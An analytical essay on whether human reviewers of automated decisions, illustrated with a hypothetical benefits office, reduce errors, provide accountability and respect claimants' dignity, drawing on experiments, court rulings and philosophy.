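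Caseworkers alone answered 49 percent of questions correctly. With a chatbot that was at least 96 percent accurate, they answered 76 percent correctly, still about 20 points below the chatbot. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38 percent right unaided, 73 percent with a correct suggestion, and about 19 percent with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by roughly two-thirds.

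The caseworkers turned about 19 percent of wrong suggestions into right answers (the correction rate) and replaced about 27 percent of right suggestions with wrong answers (the false override rate). At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 60 percent of the time. The caseworkers might do better in an office. The test questions were hard, and someone who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right answer among three or four others, whereas rejecting a wrong flag is enough to correct it.

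The caseworkers showed both automation bias and unwarranted distrust, apparently because they could not tell how good the chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, regardless of quality.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers on a simpler checking task. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an emissions figure was correct. They were told that an AI had read the figure from the table, but the researchers had written it themselves. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Missing the second kind is a failure of epistemic access, and it resembles the Michigan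 case, where the costly mistake was in how the agency averaged wages.

Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring attitudes when choosing reviewers. However, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. When most suggestions are wrong, even someone who rejects them at random will remove more errors than they add. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures. In an office where nine flags in ten are right, the correct flags they rejected could easily outweigh the errors they caught.

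Automation bias may be weaker among specialists. The 2025 survey of explainable-AI studies counted nine that found the bias and four that did not. All four involved specialists doing their usual kind of work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The Los Angeles experiment casts some doubt on this, because its participants were professionals with four years' experience on average, although they said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

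### Which remedies help

A reviewer can record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, so that the recommendation does not anchor their view. Green cites experiments in which forcing people to think first improved decisions or reduced over-reliance, as do Sterz and colleagues, but neither paper gives the size of the effect. Sterz and colleagues add that people liked systems that forced them to think first less than other systems. The benefits office would again have to mix in some unflagged claims.

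**Explanations.** Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 meta-analysis that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 one, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and the gain was measured against people working alone. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A caseworker can check an explanation such as "The employer reported wages in March", but a list of the factors that raised a score may only make the score more persuasive.

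**Training.** Sterz and colleagues say that people can get better at noticing a system's mistakes by practising on them. Green reads the evidence as showing that training reduces some automation bias but does not eliminate it, even when the training includes explicit instructions to verify the output. Neither work quantifies the improvement. The planted cases that measure d and f could also serve as training if the caseworker learns the right answers afterwards.

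**Workload.** Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine oversight. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people checked an AI model's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. That is a good reason to doubt very tight time limits, but Faas and colleagues studied how people experience the work and did not compare different workloads.

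Beck and colleagues varied how much effort a correction took. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort made people more reluctant to intervene but did not clearly change their accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect either, though it was only £0.75.

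If the system can identify its least certain flags, sending only those to the caseworker allows more time for each. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 flags are uncertain, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. The caseworker now has 30 minutes per flag instead of nine, and d/f has to exceed only about 3.3. If d and f stay at 40 percent and 2.2 percent, about 77 errors remain at the end of the month, slightly fewer than the 80 under full review. If the extra time raises d to 60 percent, about 63 remain.

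The direct evidence for dividing work in this way is thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone, with an effect size of 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, again in an exploratory comparison. Dividing one task into parts also differs somewhat from dividing up a set of cases.

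A more basic problem is that the other 700 payments would stop without any review, including 30 that should continue. A system can be wrong even when its confidence is high, especially when its data are false. In Allegheny County, the fault made the tool read some records as zero, which would not necessarily have made the model less certain. Any office that uses this remedy should also send its caseworkers a random sample of the high-confidence flags.

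### When the system is better at the task

A caseworker can pass any inspection based on the four conditions and still add errors. Suppose overrides take effect, the file is complete, and the caseworker is rested, attentive and conscientious. They decide every claim on its merits and get 85 percent right, whether the flag was right or wrong. They correct 85 of the 100 wrong flags but overturn 135 of the 900 right ones, so errors rise from 100 to 150. The caseworker has done nothing improper but is less accurate than the system.

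Sterz and colleagues could answer that this caseworker lacks enough epistemic access, because they say people have enough when they know enough to achieve their objectives. But then nobody can establish that a reviewer has enough access without measuring whether the reviewer succeeds. An inspector can check the override button, the file and the working hours. These make good review more likely and help to explain bad review, but they cannot guarantee that review reduces errors.

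Sterz and colleagues also distinguish improving accuracy from reducing risk. Here, if a wrongful stop is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment, the 85 corrections outweigh the 135 mistakes, and the caseworker reduces harm even though the office's decisions become less accurate.

Whether a person improves on an AI's decisions depends heavily on which of them is better at the task. The 2024 meta-analysis includes experiments that tested different tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. Participants using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone at detecting fake hotel reviews, but more accurate at identifying birds.

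| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Food-benefit questions, weaker chatbots | 49% | 53–73% | 57% |
| Food-benefit questions, middling chatbots | 49% | 80–93% | 73% |
| Food-benefit questions, best chatbots | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI, and the figures fit this. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who is worse than the system overall might still be useful if they can recognise the cases where they have information the system lacks, and leave the rest alone. Suppose 50 of the month's files contain a document that plainly contradicts the flag, such as a letter confirming that a job has ended, and 45 of those flags are wrong. A caseworker who overturned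 these 50 flags and approved everything else would correct 45 errors and introduce 5, cutting the total from 100 to 60.

### Who has to show that oversight works

Green concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard until they have evidence that it works. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, and show that the people overseeing it could do what the agency expected of them. Developers would test the arrangement on lay people in a laboratory, then on practitioners. The public would review the agency's case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

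Green argues that the reviewer's job is inherently awkward because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Green also worries that the promise of oversight leads people to accept bad algorithms. If officials would not trust a system without a reviewer, and the reviewer cannot fix its faults, they should improve the system or stop using it.

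The best reply comes from Allegheny County, a case Green acknowledges. Workers there had the details of the call, and they could look up the correct records even while the tool was using false ones. They had to notice when a score did not match a particular family, which did not require them to be better than the model at predicting harm to children in general. *Man and machine* similarly suggests that the few judges who outperform algorithms may be better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm lacks.

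This reply answers the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but Green's demand for evidence still applies. It also gives an agency a more useful test, which is whether its reviewers have and use independent information about the likely errors. In the benefits office, a claimant's statement or a telephone call could supply such information, but rechecking the data behind the flag would not.

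De-Arteaga and colleagues also caution that workers hired later, who have always had a score in front of them, may not catch the errors that the Allegheny workers caught. The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. An office that had shown its oversight worked would need to test it again as newer staff took over.

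## Accountability: knowledge, authority and real reasons

An office could correct all its errors without explaining any of them. A claimant who has lost a payment may also want to know who made the decision and why, and may want someone with authority to test the answer. Accountability is meant to provide both the explanation and the scrutiny. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor, who owes the explanation, and a forum, such as a court, a manager or an ombudsman, which can question the actor and judge the answer. The actor may also face consequences.

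Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but can still get a wrong put right. The consequences may never happen, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Publishing information, such as the benefits office's monthly figures, is not accountability either, because no particular person or body has to read it or can demand an answer. Consulting claimants before buying the system would not count because accountability concerns what someone has already done.

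### Accountability, blame and liability

Legal liability is distinct from accountability and moral responsibility. It is an obligation that the law imposes, such as a duty to pay compensation. One person may bear all three, or they may fall on different people.

Suppose an update from the supplier makes the benefits system misread one employer's wage records. The office manager learns of the fault and puts off the repair until the next quarter. Nobody tells the caseworker, who approves stopping a claimant's payments because the file shows wages the claimant never earned. When the claimant appeals, the caseworker is the person who can tell the tribunal why the payments stopped, but most of the blame belongs to the manager. The law may require the office to repay the claimant, whoever was at fault.

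Davidovic argues that accountability, moral responsibility and legal responsibility may each need a different institutional design. Legal responsibility may be forward-looking, as corporate liability can be, or backward-looking, to punish or repair a past harm. An organisation that wants to assign responsibility may have to divide it among the people who developed, bought and deployed the system, and the person who reviews individual cases may not be among them.

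Legal liability can fall on someone who may not have caused the harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly disease caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, without deciding which employer deserved the blame.

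Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable without being responsible. Lechterman (2021) describes both views in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. On one view, people are accountable only for what they are responsible for. On the other, which Lechterman finds in Helen Nissenbaum's work, people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. Bovens's definition fits the second view better because it requires a duty to answer but not fault, so the head of the benefits office can owe a minister an explanation of a decision that the head never saw.

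It also matters to whom a person is accountable. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which answers thoroughly to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A caseworker is in a similar position if a manager holds them to account only for how many files they close each day and no claimant can question them.

### A test for the reviewer

Suppose the benefits office wants its caseworker to be the person who answers to claimants for stopped payments. The arrangement then has to meet five conditions:

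1. The caseworker knows what the system can and cannot do.
2. They know the grounds for stopping this particular payment.
3. They know, when they decide, that they may have to answer for the decision.
4. They can decide against the system without suffering a penalty for it.
5. A forum can question them, judge their answer and bring about consequences.

A caseworker who knows nothing about the system can report that a claim scored 92 but cannot say whether that was a good reason to stop a payment. Davidovic points out that the person responsible needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief. Without that explanation, they might never be justified in using the system, and on some accounts their ignorance would excuse them when it went wrong. They need less knowledge than an engineer, and it may be enough to know that the system relies on employers' reports and cannot detect when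 an employer has entered the wrong name.

An official can have general knowledge of a system without knowing the grounds for a particular decision. For example, a caseworker may know that nine in ten of the system's flags are right and still be unable to tell a claimant why their payment stopped.

The caseworker must know in advance that they may have to explain their decisions, both because this is fair and because it affects how they work. Bovens notes that accountability is also about prevention, and people who expect questions have a reason to keep notes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but may also feel more stressed or avoid overrides they would find hard to explain. The duty to explain should therefore cover approvals as well as overrides.

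Caseworkers can be free to decide without penalty and still face consequences for deciding without good reason. A tribunal may criticise a caseworker who overrode or approved a flag for no good reason, but the office must not punish a caseworker merely for disagreeing with the system.

People must be able to use the forum. Michigan's claimants had a right of appeal, but many learned of the finding against them only after the deadline had passed. Others may not know what they can ask for. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

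A forum also needs a standard to judge by, and accountability cannot provide one. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles that people have settled by other means. A Michigan examiner who averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter could have given a full and honest explanation to a superior who used the same method. The examiner would have been accountable even though the finding could still have been wrong.

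An assessor could check much of this in an afternoon by asking the caseworker to explain 20 of last month's stops from the file, then finding out what happened to the last colleague who often disagreed with the system.

### Answering for a decision without changing it

A caseworker can meet these conditions without changing any outcome. Suppose one reads all 1,000 files, knows that about 100 of the flags are wrong, and approves every stop. The system alone would have made the same errors that month, so the 150 hours of review corrected none. But a claimant whose file contained a letter confirming that a job had ended can still ask why the caseworker approved the stop, and a tribunal can judge the answer. The caseworker must answer even if the system would have stopped the payment anyway.

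Conversely, a reviewer can correct errors without being able to justify the decisions to anyone. A caseworker with 20 years' experience might overturn flags on a hunch and cut the errors from 100 to 80, yet be unable to say in any single case what prompted the hunch.

When a clerk approves flags without reading the files, the arrangement fails the accountability test because nobody knows the grounds for the decision. The clerk may still have to answer for not reading, and has a poor excuse if they had nine minutes and a complete file. If the office allows only ten seconds for each file, the person who set that limit should explain why the files went unread.

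Philosophers have long argued about a harder case, in which a person could not have acted differently. Harry Frankfurt, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), argued that such a person can still be morally responsible. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, but he seems as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

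Something similar could happen in the benefits office. A caseworker reads a file, concludes that the payment should stop, and approves the decision. The caseworker does not know that a manager had planned to reverse any override that day. The payment would have stopped either way, but the manager's plan played no part in the caseworker's reasoning, so it does not excuse the caseworker.

Frankfurt's example is a good reason to leave counterfactual impact out of the test, but not to leave out authority. Jones is responsible because Black's plan had no influence on him. But a manager who reverses every override cannot keep this secret over months or years of oversight. Caseworkers who have seen ten overrides reversed will probably start approving flags because overriding is pointless. "I had no choice" will then be a true explanation of what they did, and Frankfurt accepted that people are not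 responsible for what they do *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

Some philosophers object that Jones did have a small alternative, since he could have begun to decide differently and forced Black to act. The caseworker had a larger alternative, because they could have entered an override and the manager's reversal would then have left a record. A tribunal could see from that record that the manager had made the decision and should explain it. An office that lets managers reverse overrides can therefore preserve accountability, as long as it records who did what and the forum can question the managers.

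### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers in a collision, whereas a moral crumple zone can protect the technology. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may stay in use as a result. The "liability sponge" of Crootof and colleagues is a similar idea, but it suggests that an organisation has put the person there to take the blame, while a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it.

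The best-known example is probably the crash of an Uber test car in March 2018, the first recorded case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct it from the official accident report. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber expected the operator to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to recognise pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. For about four seconds it classified the pedestrian as another vehicle, a bicycle or "other". It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a person's reaction time. Criminal liability fell on the operator, not the company.

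The operator bore some of the blame. They had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian even without a warning. But Uber had a poor safety culture and had designed a job in which people were likely to stop paying attention. A fair account of the crash would have to include the people who made those choices.

By the five conditions, the operator faced a forum fully able to question them and had good reason to expect to answer to it. The arrangement failed because the operator did not know in time that the software was going wrong and could do almost nothing about it once the warning came. A caseworker would be in much the same position if the office put their name on every letter but gave them only ten seconds for each file.

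Involving people more closely may make it harder to assign responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If a person and a system exchange many questions and answers, the exchange reveals more about how the decision was made but makes it harder to tell whose contribution mattered most. If the person only accepts or rejects a finished output, their contribution is clear, but the system's reasoning may not be.

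This makes it hard to divide up the blame. It matters less for accountability, because an office can name one person in advance to answer for the whole decision. But that person must also know enough to give a useful answer, and someone who has questioned the system at every stage is likely to know more than someone who saw only the result.

### Feeling responsible

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that people feel less responsible when they have no choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and after each had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, or from only four, two or one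 because a simulated AI system had greyed out the others as unsafe.

The correct action was available in the first nine videos, but every action in the last led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. Having six actions instead of two made no significant difference. The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and produces a statistic called H. Dividing H by one less than the number of participants gives a rough measure of how much of the variation in ranks the groups account for.

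| What participants rated | H | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Whether they caused or could have prevented the crash | 58.58 | 21% |
| Whether they foresaw or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

For the last row, the results in *Don't blame me* include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, but the abstract reports no change. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

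Participants with only one available action also made better and faster decisions, but reducing the number of actions from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight when the only design that improves safety leaves the person without a meaningful choice.

The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. In the last video, none of the available options would save the drone. Participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one, apparently because they seemed to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices, and their result suggests that doing so could make people feel responsible.

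The difference may have another cause. During the first nine videos, only participants with more than one available action could pick a wrong one, so some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that really were their fault. For both reasons, an office should not rely on a survey of its caseworkers' feelings to show that they have authority. It would do better to look at what happens to their overrides.

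### The reasons behind the decision

An explanation can satisfy a forum and still be false. Suppose a caseworker approves a stop because the score is 92, then searches the file for a reason to put in the letter and finds that a form arrived late. The letter gives the late form as the reason, although it had no effect on the decision. A claimant who proves that the post office lost the form still hasn't challenged the score, which was the real reason. For accountability, the stated reasons must be the ones that led the person to decide, not ones found afterwards.

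In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. But the information she later received about the assessment, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked whether European data protection law entitled her to enough information to check that the decision had really been based on what Dun & Bradstreet told her.

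The Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation is mainly meant to let them give their view of the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It must also be intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This helps accountability because the regulator or court can check the firm's explanation even when the person cannot.

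The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Where a caseworker really decides, the ruling does not cover the caseworker's reasons, but the argument for giving honest reasons is just as strong. A complete explanation from the benefits office would cover both why the system flagged the claim and why the caseworker agreed. If the caseworker agreed only because of the score, the office should say so in its letter. A tribunal could then ask whether the score was a good enough reason.

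An accurate explanation can reveal a reason that nobody would want to defend. The Dutch data protection authority gives the example of a man in Finland whose loan application was automatically rejected. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A vague letter about his credit risk would have hidden this from him and from any court.

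The example comes from draft guidance the authority issued in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should give everyone a general explanation of how they make such decisions, usually beforehand. On request, they should also explain the individual decision: which personal data the system used, the weight of each factor, any intermediate steps such as scores, and how these produced the result. Following a ruling by an Amsterdam court, the draft tells organisations to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly". A sentence with such words can be true without telling the person what happened in their case. A notice for a workshop in May, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, said the authority would publish its guidance later in the year.

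The draft also discusses software that estimates how much each factor contributed to a result. Davidovic suggested that such a tool might sometimes be enough for accountability. The authority is more doubtful. PPC Land reports that it cites a study which found that no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected, so organisations may have to add further information. The authority sees no adequate technique for the most opaque systems, and it tells organisations to establish before deployment whether they will be able to explain the decisions.

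The authority also does not accept a language model's explanation of its own output. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the explanation shows why the answer is right but not how the model arrived at it. A caseworker's letter has the same defect if its argument for stopping the payment, however good, played no part in the decision.

The office can make this less likely by having caseworkers record their reasons when they decide, before anyone appeals. It can also test these reasons with planted cases. If caseworkers say that late forms led them to approve certain stops, the office can plant similar claims in which the form arrived on time. If they approve stops just as often in these claims, the late forms probably made little difference.

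The check is not conclusive, because a caseworker may have relied on two good reasons, either of which would have been enough. Taking one away would then leave the decision unchanged. The office should therefore ask about the remaining reasons before concluding that the caseworker invented one.

### Is a responsible reviewer an effective one?

A complete file, enough time and a working override help a reviewer both to catch errors and to answer for decisions. Sterz and colleagues go further, claiming that a person is effective at oversight, by which they mean reducing risk, if and only if that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an office that also checked its reviewers' intentions could use a single test for both responsibility and effectiveness.

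The claim follows from two definitions. An effective overseer is defined as someone who meets all four conditions (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions), and a morally responsible person as someone who meets the first three. An effective overseer is therefore the same as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The inference is valid, but the conclusion depends on whether the definitions are right.

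The definition of effectiveness faces a problem when a conscientious caseworker is less accurate than the system and so adds errors by overriding it. If Sterz and colleagues reply that the caseworker did not know enough, their definition also implies that the caseworker is not responsible for the mistaken overrides. That is hard to accept, because the caseworker had a complete file, considered it carefully and can explain every choice.

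The definition of responsibility also excuses people too easily. Sterz and colleagues list being under the influence of substances among the things that can remove self-control, so a caseworker who comes to work drunk and approves every flag would not be responsible for the approvals. Most of us would blame them, because they chose to drink. The clerk who never opens a file likewise lacks knowledge only by choice. Sterz and colleagues could extend the definition to cover such earlier choices, but then the equivalence would no longer hold. The drunk caseworker would count as responsible, and might sincerely want to do the job well, but would still be useless at catching errors.

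Frankfurt's argument also raises a problem for the definition, which requires a person to be able to choose and carry out any available course of action. Sterz and colleagues refer here to guidance control, but its originators meant it not to require alternatives. The caseworker whose manager would have secretly reversed any override seems responsible for approving the stop, even though they could not have prevented it. Sterz and colleagues can fairly answer that the caseworker is responsible for the approval but not for reducing the risk. But then being responsible for reducing the risk means little more than being able to reduce it. An office would have to establish that ability first, so it would save no work by relying on the equivalence.

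None of the four conditions involves a forum, so even a perfect equivalence would leave accountability out. Sterz and colleagues treat accountability separately, as a feature of the workplace that can make oversight better or worse, and they warn against using their definition of responsibility as a model for the law. An overseer can also be accountable without having fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. They rightly call this oversight ineffective, but the overseer knows what they are doing and could do otherwise, so a tribunal would have good reason to demand an explanation.

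## Dignity: attention to the person decided about

Suppose the benefits office rightly stops a claimant's payment, and the caseworker later gives a tribunal an honest explanation. The claimant may still complain that nobody read their statement until after the payment had stopped. Neither better accuracy nor a fuller explanation would answer this complaint, because the claimant objects to how the office treated them.

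Lawyers and philosophers usually discuss such complaints under the heading of dignity, which is hard to define. Crootof and colleagues describe it as respecting individuals and ensuring that they can exercise fundamental freedoms, including self-determination. Dignity is also an issue outside weapons. Davidovic mentions end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources and social services, and notes that someone might object to leaving a medical decision to a machine even if safety and precision were not at stake.

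### The data shadow

A French law of 1978 contained rules on automated decisions, and a European directive of 1995 gave people a qualified right not to be subject to some decisions based solely on automated processing. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, explains the reasons for that right. The European Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions important to them. It feared that powerful institutions would decide based only on someone's "data shadow", the picture of a person formed by their records.

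Bygrave adds that these images are often thin and misleading, yet could displace the actual person's authority over who they are. Organisations used to collect most of the facts for an assessment from the person concerned. As they came to rely on databases held by others, Bygrave foresaw decisions that needed no input from that person. The benefits system already works this way when it uses an employer's wage reports to flag a claim without anyone asking the claimant anything.

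Even accurate records can support more than one picture of a person. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, argues that our behaviour can always be computed in other ways, so each of us has several potential identities. Three missed appointments in one spring could suggest that a claimant is unreliable, or that they were caring for a dying parent. The claimant is the obvious person to offer the second explanation, but can do so only if someone at the office will listen.

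### Treating a person as an object

In *Objectification*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995) lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing. She was writing mainly about sex, and two of the seven, treating someone as property and treating them as something one may break or violate, have little to do with benefit claims. Four others fit the complaint about automated decisions well. The first three definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*.

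- **Denial of autonomy:** treating a person as lacking self-determination. The office settles what kind of claimant someone is without letting them dispute it.
- **Inertness:** treating a person as lacking agency. The claimant is someone to whom a decision happens.
- **Fungibility:** treating a person as interchangeable with others. Everyone with the same recorded data gets the same score.
- **Denial of subjectivity:** treating a person's experiences and feelings as if they did not count.

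The remaining item is instrumentality, which means using someone as a tool. An office might do this if it stopped payments to meet a savings target, but the fault would then lie with the target, not the automation.

Treating people as interchangeable is not always objectionable. A bus driver who charges every adult the same fare insults nobody. Treating like cases alike is also a kind of fairness, and computers are good at it. Whether an official or a computer decides, treating people as interchangeable becomes an insult when the decision is serious and nobody takes notice of something the claimant has said that might set their case apart.

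### Two versions of the argument

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument that a human reviewer protects dignity. In the strong form, having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. In the weak form, which they call "perhaps more palatable", the reviewer matters because of what the reviewer does, such as considering someone's circumstances or giving them a chance to contest the decision.

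The strong form requires a person to make the final decision. A switch who lets a decision go ahead does not meet this test, because the system made the decision. A gate may meet it, but a signature is not enough. Bygrave argues that a decision formally attributed to a person is still automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became official.

One defence of the strong form is that a decision about someone is more than a result. Bygrave observes that deciding about a person ordinarily involves adopting an attitude or stance towards them. If only people can do that, a claimant whose payment a machine stops has lost money without anyone having judged that they should. (Bygrave himself thinks that software output can count as a decision in law.) This defence is most persuasive for the gravest decisions, such as whether to kill someone.

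But the strong form is hard to separate from the weak one. Its defenders would presumably agree that a clerk who signs without looking shows the claimant no respect. Respect must then come from something this clerk failed to do, and the obvious candidates, such as considering the claimant's situation, are what the weak form relies on.

The weak form concerns individual attention, meaning a person's consideration of the particular human being decided about, including what that human being has said. Its test has three conditions:

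1. Before the decision takes effect, someone considers the claimant's circumstances and any statement they have made.
2. That person is open to being moved by what they read or hear, and can act on it.
3. They reply to the claimant.

The timing matters because a claimant's words cannot influence a decision that has already taken effect. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a doctor who delivers momentous news may add an important human element even when an algorithm reached the conclusion. That human element is valuable, but it doesn't give the patient a chance to be heard.

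Being open means that the caseworker would decide differently if the statement gave a good enough reason. The caseworker also needs the authority to do so, or the claimant has no chance of changing the outcome.

The reply shows the claimant that someone understood their point, or lets them correct a misunderstanding. It can be much shorter than the explanation that accountability requires. "You told us that you were caring for your father in March, but the rules excuse only one missed appointment" would be enough.

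An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other. A supervisor who reads every statement and replies, but lets most stops go ahead automatically, can pass the weak test but not the strong test. An official who thinks hard about each claim but looks only at the score passes the strong test and fails the weak one.

### Attention that changes nothing

Suppose the claimant who was nursing their father missed three appointments, and the system flags the claim. The caseworker reads the claimant's statement and checks whether an exemption for carers applies. It covers only registered carers, and this claimant had not registered. The caseworker approves the stop and writes back to explain why the exemption didn't apply.

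The system alone would also have stopped the payment, so the caseworker did not change the outcome. But the caseworker would have continued the payment if the claimant had registered, so the claimant got a real hearing.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) illustrates how empathy can lead to fairer results with a teacher who talks to a failing student instead of assuming laziness. The teacher learns that the student has a learning disability, or is looking after siblings, and can then extend a deadline or arrange tutoring. But a teacher who had the same conversation and found no reason to extend the deadline would have given the student just as much attention.

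Conversely, a reviewer can be highly accurate without paying attention to anyone. Suppose a reviewer sees only the system's scores, including one for each type of evidence, and has learned that a particular pattern in them usually means an employer has mixed up two workers' records. The reviewer overturns 85 of the month's 100 wrong flags and only 5 of the 900 right ones, which cuts errors from 100 to 20.

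This reviewer corrects errors very well, but they fail the weak test for all 1,000 claimants, including the 85 whose payments they saved, because they never learned anything that a claimant had said. They pass the strong test because they make every final decision themselves. A claimant could still complain that nobody had listened, just as they could if the machine had decided, so I find it hard to see what the strong test has protected.

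### Evidence of attention

An assessor cannot observe consideration directly, and the records that offices usually keep provide little evidence of it. A signature identifies who is answerable for the decision but not what they did before signing. A log may show that a file was open for nine minutes even if nobody was reading it. A short time does not always mean carelessness either, since a two-line statement takes seconds to read. Time records are more useful for ruling out attention, because nobody can properly read a four-page statement in ten seconds.

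Signs that the caseworker engaged with the statement are better evidence, such as a phone call to ask about something in it, or a note written before the decision that mentions a fact found only in the statement. A detailed reply is no longer good evidence by itself, because software can now produce one in seconds. The office would also have to know who wrote the reply and whether they had read the statement first.

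None of this shows that the caseworker was open to changing their mind. To test this, the office could again use planted cases, this time in pairs that are identical except that one statement gives a reason the rules accept, such as a hospital stay on the day of a missed appointment. A caseworker who reads the statements and is open to them should reach different decisions on the two cases in most pairs. A caseworker who stops both payments in every pair is either not reading the statements or not open to them. Forty pairs, or 80 claims, would take about 12 hours at nine minutes a claim.

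The method reveals a caseworker's habits, but not whether they paid attention to a particular claimant. The office would also have to spread the pairs out, or the caseworker would notice the repetition.

### How people judge human and machine decisions

Researchers have mostly studied whether people *perceive* a decision as legitimate or fair, which is easier to measure than respect. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), recruited 599 people online. Each rated 30 short descriptions of government decisions, ranging from which potholes to repair to which prisoners to parole. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". One group read about decisions by people, and the other about decisions by a computer program.

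| Who decided, and with what safeguard | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional hired to oversee it | 8.94 |
| Program, with citizens notified that a program decides | −3.86 |
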